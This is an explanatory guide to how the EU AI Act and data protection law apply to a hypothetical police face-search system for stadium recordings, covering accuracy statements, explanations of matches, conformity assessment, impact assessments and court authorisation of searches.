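> Version 4.2 searches faces from this stadium's recordings, after an incident, against at most 20,000 records. These figures apply only at a threshold of 0.74. We ran 3,000 searches for people outside the database, using stored photos that we degraded to resemble the stadium's footage. The system wrongly returned someone in 7 searches (0.2%), 2 of the 2,450 for the larger group (0.1%) and 5 of the 550 for the smaller group (0.9%). The smaller group's true rate could be as high as 1.9%. We also filmed 300 enrolled volunteers at real matches, in daylight and under floodlights. The system missed 8 of them (2.7%), but it missed 120 when they wore caps and scarves. We are 95% confident that each overall true rate, excluding the test with caps and scarves, is below its target of 0.5% for false positives or 5% for misses. If both rates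 were as high as their targets, about 80% of matches would be right when 100 of 5,000 searches concern enrolled people, and about 16% when only 5 do. The system rejects faces less than 60 pixels wide and cannot reliably distinguish identical twins. Two trained officers must check every match.

The force can use this to see when the figures no longer apply, for example if it enrols another 5,000 people or replaces the cameras. It can also compare its own season's results with those in the last paragraph, which it could not do with a single percentage.

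The provider should also find out whether officers understand the statement. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, lists as one measure evaluating whether users gain an adequate understanding of a system's limitations and uncertainties. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that a significant proportion of the test persons confirm that the explanations are clear. This is a weaker criterion, because people can find a text clear and still misunderstand it. A better test is to ask 20 officers how likely a match with a score of 0.81 is to be right. The correct answer is that they can't tell from the score alone, and if several officers answer "81%", the provider has to rewrite the instructions.

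### Who learns about a police search

Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people if an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. For the police, the European Commission's *Article 26* page refers instead to Article 13 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for criminal justice. The directive requires the police to tell the public in general terms who processes the data, for what purposes and how to complain. In specific cases, they must also give individuals further information. National law may allow them to delay, limit or omit this further information where necessary and proportionate, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation.

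A web page and signs at the stadium could cover the general information. Deciding whom to inform individually is harder. The force cannot write to an unknown man in a recording. The software compares each of the 20,000 enrolled people with a new face 5,000 times a season, and they would not want a letter about every comparison. The force could tell people about the searches when it enrols them, and contact a candidate individually if officers act on a match. In the sample entry, it should therefore contact the man with record 08817 but probably not the man with record 15302, whom both officers rejected.

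Article 86 goes further and gives people a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies if:

- the deployer has taken a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly
- the person considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse.

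An arrest would clearly qualify, and questioning someone as a suspect probably would too, but looking up their address might not. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers how the police used the match, but not the inner workings of the neural network.

The UK data protection regulator's guidance offers a useful distinction. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* separates explanations of the process, meaning how an organisation designs and governs its system, from explanations of the outcome in a particular case. A letter to the man with record 08817 could give him both:

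> On 13 March, software compared a face from a recording of an assault with 20,000 police records. It returned your photo and one other. Two trained officers compared your photo with the recording and wrongly concluded that you were the man in it. We questioned you because of their conclusion and had no other evidence against you. Your employer's records showed that you were at work, and we have removed the lead from all our files. In tests, the software wrongly returned someone in about one in 430 searches for people who were not in the database. You can complain to the data protection authority or claim compensation.

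Almost every fact in the letter comes from the log or the accuracy statement, so a force with poor records could not write it. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 has considerable limits in police work. National or EU law can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Someone who never learns about the search also cannot ask for an explanation. If the police lawfully withhold notice of the search during an investigation, they should record a date for reconsidering this, because otherwise a temporary restriction can easily become permanent.

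It is also unclear when the right begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, from before the 2026 amendment, gives 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the postponement to December 2027 as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right already applies. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the classification rules are postponed, so a police force could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. A force that already uses face search would be wise to answer requests now.

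### What can explain a face match?

The letter explains what people did with the match but not why the software gave record 08817 a score of 0.81. A defence lawyer might well ask for that explanation.

In *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (2020), the NIST researchers Phillips and Przybocki propose that a system should give a reason for each decision, that the user should understand the reason, and that the reason should describe how the system actually reached the result. The system should also refuse cases it was not designed or tested for. An explanation can be accurate even when the match is wrong, if it describes how the error came about. It can also be plausible but false, for example if it cites the shape of the nose when the network responded to something else.

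The simplest explanation is the similarity score, but it means little without test results for comparison. Suppose 210 of the 300 enrolled volunteers scored at least 0.81 against their own records, and three of the 3,000 searches for strangers also scored that high. Such a score is then 700 times as common for the right person (70%) as for a stranger (0.1%). About 93% of matches with such scores will be right if 100 of 5,000 searches concern enrolled people, but only about 41% if five do. A court would need to know all of this, and that the figure of 700 is uncertain because it is based on only three false matches.

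Heat maps colour the parts of a face that influenced the score. One way to make them is to cover random patches of the image many times and record how the score changes. The areas that lower the score most when covered are the most important. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (Lu and Ebrahimi, 2023) adapts this approach to faces. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) instead works backwards through the network from the template to the image. It produces one map of similar areas and another of dissimilar areas to explain why a system accepts or rejects a pair of images.

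Most of this research concerns comparisons of two faces. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports no known earlier work that used such maps to explain identification. It proposes a map for each of the top candidates that marks the parts resembling the face in the search image, so that a user can see why one person ranks above another.

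Researchers have found ways to test whether a map reflects how the software recognises faces. *Discriminative Deep Feature Visualization for Explainable Face Recognition* (2023) describes a "hiding game" that blurs the pixels a map marks as least important. If the software still recognises the faces, the map has probably identified the parts that matter. This is progress since 2020, when Phillips and Przybocki reported that researchers had no performance measures for explanations. But the game doesn't test whether an officer makes better decisions with the map.

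A heat map may not help reviewers or courts. Because a lookalike resembles the person in the recording, even a perfectly accurate map might highlight the same eyes and nose for a false match as for a correct one. The map could also make people more likely to accept the software's answer, which they already do too readily. No published experiment seems to have tested whether heat maps help face reviewers or courts. Until one does, the stadium system should leave them off the reviewers' screen. Engineers can still use them, for instance to discover that the network is responding to a club badge on a cap.

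The third option is a comparison by a forensic examiner, who studies the two faces in detail, writes a report and can answer questions in court. Specialist examiners outperformed ordinary passport staff on candidate lists in White and colleagues' experiment, which is some evidence that their judgement is useful. However, the report explains the examiner's conclusion, not the software's. Even that explanation may not be fully accurate, since Phillips and Przybocki cite research showing that people do not know which facial features are critical for recognising someone. They thought the technology of 2020 could not produce such a report automatically. A language model could now write a fluent one, but it might be plausible without describing how the matching software works.

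Phillips and Przybocki expect people to need different amounts of detail. An officer deciding whether to question someone needs little, a detective building a case needs more, and a jury needs to know in plain language how the system performs in similar and dissimilar situations. A convicted person preparing an appeal may want to examine every detail. In the stadium case, the log entry, the test results and an examiner's report would meet most of these needs better than a coloured picture of a face. The court should also hear that the software selected this man because of his resemblance, which makes the resemblance weaker evidence.

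The provider could test heat maps with little extra work by extending its experiment with 100 false and 380 correct matches. It would show the maps to half of the officers and count the false matches that each half accepted. If the maps made no difference, or made officers more confident without making them more accurate, the provider should say so in the instructions for use.

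## Proving conformity before the system is sold

The provider of the stadium system now has a risk file, test reports, a log format and instructions for use. Before it can sell the system, it has to turn these into a technical file, get the system through a conformity assessment and sign a declaration that the system complies with the Act. Unlike a vendor of software that sorts job applications, a vendor of face search software currently can't do all of this alone, because the technical standards that would let it assess itself are not finished.

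### Eight steps and their proof

| Step | What the provider does | Proof an assessor would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Sets out how it designs, tests, changes and monitors the system, and who is responsible | Written procedures, and records showing that staff followed them |
| Technical file (Article 11, Annex IV) | Documents how the system meets Articles 8 to 15 | An index, and test reports with dates and signatures |
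| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Checks the system itself or has an outside body do so | A certificate, or a record of each internal check |
| Declaration of conformity (Article 47) | Takes sole responsibility for compliance | A signed, machine-readable declaration for the version assessed |
| CE marking (Article 48) | Puts the EU's conformity mark on the product or, for software, in its interface | The mark, where users can easily find it |
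| Registration (Article 49) | Enters itself and the system in an EU database | The entry, with the same purpose as in the instructions |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Collects and analyses data on the system in use | A plan, the latest figures and the decisions based on them |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Reports serious incidents to the authorities | A named person, deadlines and any past reports |

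The last two steps take place after the sale, but the provider has to prepare for them beforehand. The monitoring plan belongs in the technical file and the incident reporting procedure in the quality management system.

An assessor should pick one release, such as version 4.2 of the stadium software, and ask who approved it, which tests it failed along the way and what the engineers changed as a result. Reading a quality manual reveals little by comparison. If nobody can answer the questions, the procedures have been written down but are not being followed.

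Much of the technical file repeats earlier work. Providers can more easily overlook the explanations it requires, such as why the chosen performance metrics suit the system and how they met each requirement for which they followed no official standard. The file must also describe any ready-made network the provider used, and the provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market. If the police force is itself the provider, the file stays on police premises, but the supervising authority can examine it or obtain a copy.

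The European Union's 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", submit the technical file on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The form reduces paperwork but not the evidence needed. A start-up still needs as many test searches as a large company to support the same claim about its error rate.

If a system processes personal data, as every face search does, the provider must declare that it complies with EU data protection law as well as the Act. Whether a police search is lawful depends partly on what the police do, so the provider should take legal advice before signing the declaration.

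### When a provider may assess itself

Providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, such as recruitment software, use the internal control procedure in Annex VI. They check their own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirm that they developed the system as the documentation describes. Biometric systems fall under point 1, for which Article 43 allows internal control only if the provider has applied the relevant standards.

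A harmonised standard is a European technical standard made at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider's system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can write common specifications, which have a similar effect. The table summarises Article 43(1), part of which appears on SpringLex, a legal text site.

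| Situation | Route for a biometric system |
|---|---|
| The provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Neither standards nor common specifications exist | Notified body |
| Standards exist, but the provider has applied only part of them or none | Notified body |
| Only common specifications exist, and the provider has not applied them | Notified body |
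| The Commission has cited a standard with a restriction | Notified body for the restricted part |

Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data. It can require further tests or run its own. If it still cannot determine whether the system complies, it can request access to the trained model. Its certificate for an Annex III system is valid for up to four years, and it audits the provider during that period.

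The provider can normally choose any notified body. But if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* page shows. For police systems, that authority is the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The 2026 amendment did not change any of these rules.

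Such an authority has no commercial reason to please a vendor. But it also supervises the system after certifying it, so it may have to admit its own mistake if the system proves faulty. It may also lack a biometrics laboratory, though it could presumably hire one, since notified bodies can subcontract work with the provider's agreement. A vendor that sells the same product to police forces and airports would apparently need two assessments.

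The police exception changes who carries out an outside assessment but not when the Act requires one. Once standards cover all the requirements, a vendor that applies them could certify its own face search system for police without an outside assessment.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) identifies Article 46 as the exception that allows a system to enter service before its assessment is complete. The authority can grant temporary permission for exceptional reasons such as public security. In an emergency, the police can start using the system first and apply for permission without undue delay, but if the authority refuses, they must stop and discard all the results.

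### One standard is ready

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard for the Act, EN 18286, in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard describes a quality management system for AI providers in any sector.

The Commission has also cited the quality management standard in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the legal act is Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard applied from 14 October 2026. A week later, the European Parliament's research service reported that the other standards were still in development.

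Following EN 18286 does not entitle biometric providers to assess themselves, because it covers the provider's organisation under Article 17, whereas Article 43 requires standards on the system itself under Articles 8 to 15. Even its legal effect on Article 17 is slightly uncertain, because the European Commission's 2025 request for standards described the presumption of compliance as covering Articles 9 to 15, and Article 40 does not mention quality management. In practice, though, an assessor would need a good reason to reject a quality management system that follows the standard.

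Common specifications are unlikely to replace the missing standards soon. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning any at that stage and might issue guidance instead. Guidance could help a provider write its technical file, but it would not allow the provider to use internal control. Anyone who wants to launch a face search system after 2 December 2027 should plan for an outside assessment now, and reconsider only if the Commission cites the standards in time.

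The existing ISO standards for biometrics are still useful. A test report that follows ISO/IEC 19795 shows that the provider counted errors in a recognised way, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 does the same for attacks with photos and masks. The assessor can repeat the tests and compare the results with those of other products. But these standards don't set acceptable error rates, and following them doesn't show that the risk management, logs or human oversight are adequate. The Commission has not cited them under the Act, so following them creates no presumption of conformity. The provider should list them in the technical file to help explain how it met Article 15.

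The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the AI Act because the standard's objectives and concept of risk differ from the Act's. A vendor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 still has to show that its quality management meets Article 17.

### Should private bodies write these standards?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their standards will help decide whether a police face search is acceptable. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that harmonised standards should be written as openly as laws, because the EU's highest court treats them as part of EU law. But the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings are secret, and a few large companies dominate the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations and make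 consultants name their clients.

The European Commission replied that it requests the standards, observes the drafting and can refuse to cite the result. It had seven observers on the AI committee, and its review of all the drafts in February 2025 found several problems. Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after the Commission cites it, and anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The Commission also considers it reasonable for industry to have a central role, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of standards.

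On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence because the Commission has no official statistics and the members' list doesn't show professional affiliations. An "independent" could be a consultant with undisclosed clients, which was one of the group's concerns. But outsiders have some influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group on the quality management standard, and the consumer organisation ANEC helped write it.

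The Commission's strongest legal argument is that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the public has no right to see it as law before then. The argument is weak in that the experts have already made the important choices by the time the public gains that right. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman's office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

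This criticism is particularly relevant to biometrics. If a future accuracy standard limits the difference in error rates between groups, a private committee will have decided how much more often innocent members of one group may come under suspicion. If the standard addresses these differences without setting a limit, each provider will choose its own and might then certify its own system because it followed the standard. Legislators could prevent this self-certification by requiring an outside assessment of police systems even when standards exist. The Commission could also set the limits itself in common specifications, after a public consultation.

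### Accredited or notified?

Some companies already offer to assess biometric systems. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that the Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited the testing company DEKRA, which says it is the first. The British standards organisation BSI also says it is accredited to assess these systems in *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*.

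Accreditation means that a national accreditation body has confirmed a company's competence. To become a notified body, the company also needs a member state to designate it and notify the Commission and the other member states, which have a short period to object. The company can issue certificates under the Act only after this process. Neither DEKRA's announcement nor BSI's page mentions notification, so neither shows that the company can issue a valid certificate yet.

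Before signing a contract, a provider should check the Commission's NANDO database to see which bodies are notified for biometrics. The 2026 amendment created codes for the types of AI system a body may assess. The codes relevant to a face search system are AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification) and AIH 0204 (systems that process images and video). A body notified only for emotion recognition (AIB 0203) could not certify a face search system.

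### The stadium system's evidence index

Suppose the stadium system is due to enter service in February 2028 and the missing standards are still unavailable. The provider must follow Annex VII and, because the system is for the police, apply to the market surveillance authority. DEKRA or BSI could help with tests but could not replace the authority.

The provider can put a one-page index at the front of the technical file. This example is for version 4.2, with a threshold of 0.74 and at most 20,000 records. All its results are invented.

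| Requirement | Document | Result | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (Article 6) | Statement of purpose | Recorded footage only, after an incident | No fixed delay before a search |
| Risks (9) | Risk file | Software refused record 20,001 and all 100 searches outside the marked area or period | Officers could mark a false incident |
| Data (10) | Supplier's list of training sets | Name, version and licence of each set | Supplier checked only a sample of the labels |
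| Logs (12) | Sample entry and tampering test | Auditor's change detected | The force holds the logs |
| Instructions (13) | Instructions and comprehension test | 18 of 20 officers interpreted a score correctly | Two officers need more training |
| Oversight (14) | Review experiment | Both officers accepted 4 of 100 false matches | True rate could be about 9% |
| Accuracy (15) | Test report | 7 false positives in 3,000 searches, 8 misses in 300 | 120 misses in 300 with caps and scarves |
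| Differences between groups (10) | Results by group | 5 false positives in 550 searches for the smaller group | True rate could be 1.9% |
| Attacks (15) | Red-team report | All 30 changes to the database detected | Covers only the methods tried |
| Quality management (17) | Manual and release records | Follows EN 18286 | No complete yearly cycle yet |
| Monitoring (72) | Monitoring plan | Review after 34 false matches in a season | Depends on figures from the force |

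Each entry should also carry a version number, a date and the name of the person who signed the document. The provider should include weak points, because a competent assessor will find them anyway and the provider can prepare an answer to each.

Whether the smaller group's result is good enough depends on the limit chosen before the test. Five errors in 550 searches would just support a promise that the false positive rate is at most 2% for every group, but not a promise of 1%. Supporting the 1% limit would take a test of about 1,050 searches with only five errors, and at the measured rate such a test would produce nine or ten. More testing would therefore probably not help, and the provider would need a higher threshold or better software.

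### When retraining requires a new assessment

If the supplier retrains the network with more faces from the smaller group, the new templates will not be comparable with the old ones. The provider then has to regenerate all 20,000 templates from the stored photos and set a new threshold.

Unplanned retraining that affects compliance is a substantial modification and requires a new conformity assessment. It is unclear whether an improvement also "affects" compliance. The provider can avoid the question by including a plan for retraining in the original technical file, for example:

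- The supplier may add training photos but not change the network's design or the system's purpose.
- The provider sets the threshold again by the same method.
- It repeats the accuracy, group and attack tests with people whose photos the engineers have not used.
- It releases the new version only if every result meets the original limits.

A plan that merely allows "improvements to the model" should not satisfy an assessor, because it would cover almost any change. Under Annex VII, the provider must also tell the body that issued the certificate about intended changes that could affect compliance. That body decides whether the changes need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

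Doubling the database limit to 40,000 records would change the stated purpose, so the system would need a new assessment even if the network stayed the same.

### Monitoring a system that the police control

Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. However, a recital included in *CHAPTER IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the relevant articles, exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces, so the provider cannot rely on this duty to demand the stadium logs.

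It can ask for totals in the contract instead, such as the number of searches, matches and leads that officers later ruled out, broken down by group where lawful. If the false positive rate were exactly at its 0.5% target, 34 or more false matches would occur in only about 4% of seasons, so 34 is a reasonable trigger for a review. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

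Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A false match that an officer rejects is not a serious incident. The wrongful questioning in March 2028 is harder to judge, because a software error does not automatically breach someone's rights. If the police had arrested the man based only on the match, the provider should probably have reported it.

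The provider normally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. The period can start when the deployer learns of the incident. If the force discovered its mistake on 24 March, the report could be due by 8 April, even if the vendor didn't hear about it until April. The contract should therefore require the force to tell the vendor immediately. The vendor can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

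### Systems already in use

As with the right to an explanation, the 2026 amendment did not postpone Articles 43, 47 to 49, 72 and 73. But these articles also concern only high-risk systems, so providers can reasonably treat 2 December 2027 as the starting date for all of them.

A system already on the market before that date needs no conformity assessment until its design changes significantly or, if it is for public authorities, until August 2030 at the latest. Recital 177 of the Act equates a "significant change" to such a system with a substantial modification. An older system has never had a conformity assessment, so no approved plan can cover its retraining. A vendor that retrained it to reduce false matches in one group might therefore have to put the whole system through the assessment, which it could have put off until 2030 by leaving the bias alone. The rule may discourage improvements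 that the Act is meant to encourage. Police forces can counter this by requiring regular tests and corrections in their contracts.

AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as the asylum fingerprint system Eurodac, have a later deadline, the end of 2030, if they enter service before 2 August 2027.

### A register the public cannot read

A company that sells a face search system to football clubs has to register it in the public part of the EU database. Article 49 requires police, migration and border systems to be registered in a secure section that only the Commission and the supervising authorities can read, so supporters could not look up a system the police use on the same crowd.

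The secure entry names the provider, the system and its purpose, but it also leaves out the description of the system's data and operating logic, the certificate, the declaration and the instructions for use. Keeping camera positions or current investigations secret makes sense, but it is harder to justify hiding that a police force uses face search and for what purpose, since neither fact would help a suspect much. The force can publish this information itself, together with a summary of the test results.

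### Fines

The amended Act, which Osborne Clarke has published with the changes marked, sets these maximum fines:

| Infringement | Maximum for most companies, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| A prohibited practice, such as an unlawful live search | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breach of a provider's main duties, such as selling without a conformity assessment | €15 million or 3% |
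| Incorrect or misleading information in reply to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% |

For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps for the last two rows. A vendor with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million that skipped the conformity assessment would now risk a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

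Failures in monitoring and incident reporting are not listed separately among these infringements, so national penalty rules are especially important for them. Each member state also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. A police force that builds its own system might therefore face no fine in one country and a large one in another, although the supervising authority could still order it to correct the system or stop using it.

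## What the organisation using the system must do

Even if the stadium system passes its conformity assessment, the police could still break the law the first time they search with it. The certificate confirms that the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems, but neither the certificate nor the Act permits anyone to process the biometric data of 20,000 people.

According to recital 38 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the Act is not intended to give the police a legal basis for processing personal data. For searches of recordings, recital 39 refers the police to Article 10 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the data protection law for criminal justice. Under that article, the police may use biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and, as a rule, authorised by national law.

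Many states, including Italy and the Netherlands, had simply copied Article 10 into national law, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, objects to this. A supporter cannot tell from a law that merely repeats "strictly necessary" whether lighting a flare could lead to a face search.

A football club that searches faces for its own purposes falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits this use of biometric data with limited exceptions. According to Recital 39 of the AI Act, national authorities have already banned some remote identification outside law enforcement.

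Under Article 26 of the Act (European Commission text), deployers must follow the instructions for use, appoint competent people to oversee the system and make sure that the input data suit its purpose. They must suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. A public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU database. Under Article 82 (Osborne Clarke's edition), the supervising authority can demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights.

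These duties share the postponed start dates of the other high-risk rules, but data protection law already applies.

### Three assessments, one set of evidence

The stadium force has to complete two impact assessments, and ALTAI can help with both.

The data protection impact assessment covers the risks of processing personal data. For the stadium, it should explain why each category of people is in the database, who can see their records and when the force deletes them. Where the assessment is mandatory, Article 26(9) requires deployers to use the provider's instructions to carry it out.

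The broader fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is compulsory for public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain users of credit scoring and insurance systems. A football club would usually not have to carry one out, even if it searched more faces than the police.

Article 27 requires six items. The last column shows where the stadium force can find most of the material.

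| Required content | Stadium answer | Existing material |
|---|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | An officer marks an incident and picks a frame, and two officers review the candidates | Statement of purpose |
| Period and frequency of use | One season, about 5,000 searches | Count of searches by type of incident |
| People and groups affected | Enrolled people and spectators, including children | Data protection assessment; ALTAI fairness answers |
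| Specific risks of harm | False suspicion, more often in the smaller group; fear of joining a lawful protest | Risk file; error rates by group; survey of supporters |
| Human oversight | Two reviewers who cannot see each other's answers | Instructions for use; review experiment |
| Response if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | Removal of false leads, an explanation and a way to claim compensation | ALTAI accountability answers |

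The force must complete the assessment before it first uses the system, send the results to the market surveillance authority and update them when the facts change. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the provider. But an assessment the provider made for another city cannot cover the crowd at this stadium or this force's practices.

ALTAI is useful because Article 27 does not name specific rights. ALTAI starts with questions on discrimination, children's rights, data protection, and the freedoms of expression and assembly, followed by questions on the seven requirements. Its privacy questions cover the system's effect on people's privacy and integrity, and measures such as collecting less data. A team that answers these questions before buying a system can still change what it buys.

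Since the 2026 amendment, a deployer may refer to the data protection assessment in the rights assessment, or copy parts of it across. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) warns that this could narrow the rights assessment to data protection. The stadium faces this risk. It can reuse a paragraph on encryption and deletion dates without harm, but that paragraph does not cover supporters who leave a banner at home.

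There is still no official template for the rights assessment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In the meantime, public authorities can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which divides the assessment into five phases.

### Searching recordings under Article 26(10)

Under Article 26(10), police who use a biometric identification system on recorded material for a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of an offence must request authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They must make the request beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop using the system for that search at once and delete the personal data linked to that use.

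The article only requires the police to *request* authorisation within 48 hours, so a search could continue for longer while they wait for the decision. The Commission's summary of the article says that they must *obtain* authorisation within that time.

The police need no authorisation when they first try to find out who a possible suspect is, provided they rely on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". This exception covers most of what the stadium force does. If a recording shows an unknown man punching a steward, officers may search for his face without asking a judge. The exception should not apply to a man who is only seen standing beside the attacker, because the facts do not point to him as a suspect.

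If the search produces a name and officers then want to find the same man in recordings of four earlier matches, they need authorisation because they are now looking for a known suspect. They would also be going beyond the system's stated purpose by using it in reverse, to search for one known face among thousands of unknown ones.

Other limits apply whether or not a search needs authorisation:

- The police may not search in an untargeted way. There must be a link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person.
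- They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects, such as an arrest, based solely on the match.
- They record every use in the police file, which the supervising authorities can request.
- They report on their use every year to the market surveillance and data protection authorities, without sensitive operational data.

The wording on authorisation mentions suspects and convicted people but omits witnesses, so the police might need a judge's approval to search for a known attacker but not for someone who saw the attack. Data protection law still protects the witness by allowing the search only where it is strictly necessary.

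EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* argues that police searches of recordings are in effect banned until states adapt their laws to the Act. This claim is too broad, because Article 26(10) does not require a new national law. It may be true in a country whose law only copies the data protection directive.

### The stricter procedure for live searches

Even a live search that falls under one of the exceptions to the ban has to meet the conditions in Article 5(2) to (7).

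| | Recordings: Article 26(10) | Live: Article 5(2) to (7) |
|---|---|---|
| National law | No special law under the Act, but data protection law requires a legal basis | A law that permits live use and names the purposes and offences |
| Offences, for searches for suspects | Any specific offence | Listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Who authorises | A court, or an administrative authority subject to court review | A court or an *independent* administrative authority |
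| Deadline for an urgent request | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| No authorisation needed | Initial identification of a suspect | Never |
| After a refusal | Stop and delete the linked personal data | Stop and delete all data, results and outputs |
| Reporting | Yearly report by the police | Notice of every use to two authorities, which report yearly to the Commission |

The police must complete the rights assessment and register the system before a court can authorise live use, though registration can wait in an emergency. The rights assessment examines the system in general, and the court must then decide whether the particular use is necessary and proportionate. Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Commission intends this "double assessment".

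The police may use a live system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and only for the time and in the area strictly necessary. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines relax the single-target rule for terrorist threats. Under Recital 34, the reference database must also be appropriate for each use. If the stadium police were authorised to look for one man suspected of grievous assault, they could hardly justify loading all 20,000 records.

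Member states can refuse to allow live use, or allow it for fewer purposes than the Act does. Ireland and Denmark are not bound by these rules or by Article 26(10), because they have special positions in EU justice policy.

### Which states have legislated

Sweden has opted in. The Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition* announced parliament's approval, and Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* gave 1 July 2026 as the expected start. The Act allows live searches for any missing person, but the Swedish law, Svensk författningssamling's *SFS 2026:806* (2026), allows them only if the police suspect that the person is the victim of a crime. The reasons for a search must also outweigh the intrusion. A government regulation, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande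 ändamål* (2026), requires that the data protection authority be notified of every use. A committee report from the Riksdag records that parliament rejected motions on authorisation, on telling people about searches and on a time limit for the law.

Italy's route was more contentious. In late July 2026, responding to the Italian plan, a Commission spokesperson called the rule against tracking people's daily movements in public "a clear ban" (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue*, 2026). The government replied that it would respect EU law. A parliamentary committee then proposed that the "competent magistrate" should authorise live use (Cinelli, *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera*, 2026). Italian magistrates include prosecutors as well as judges, and a prosecutor leading the investigation would be a doubtful choice for an independent check. The government approved an amended decree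 on 4 August (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia*, 2026). By 1 October, Italy was switching on live recognition (McConvey, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*, 2026).

Germany's lower house approved live facial recognition by the federal police in July, but too few members were present to make the decision final, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*. The bill still had to go to the upper house.

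EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* argues that Hungary's 2025 surveillance laws breach the Act's ban on live identification. Live use requires a national law, but that law cannot legalise a use the Act forbids.

### Is the stadium search necessary?

A search is necessary if nothing less intrusive would achieve the same aim, and proportionate if the benefit outweighs the harm. The police force should apply both tests to each part of the system, because a good reason for searching for violent attackers does not justify including every record in the database.

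Suppose 12,000 of the 20,000 enrolled people were once arrested but never convicted. Removing them would lower the false positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.2%. If the force also lost five correct matches a season as a result, it would have 90 correct matches and ten false ones, instead of 95 and 25. The loss to the police would be small compared with the gain for those 12,000 people, so it would be hard to call keeping their records strictly necessary.

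Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 searches concern flares. A flare thrown into a family stand could blind somebody, but most supporters who light one just hold it up. The force could therefore limit searches to violent offences, including throwing flares at people.

The force can also identify someone in other ways. Tickets may show who bought a seat, and officers who attend every match know many supporters by sight. A ticket check also intrudes on privacy, but it involves one seat instead of thousands of police records. The force should try these methods first and, if they fail, log why.

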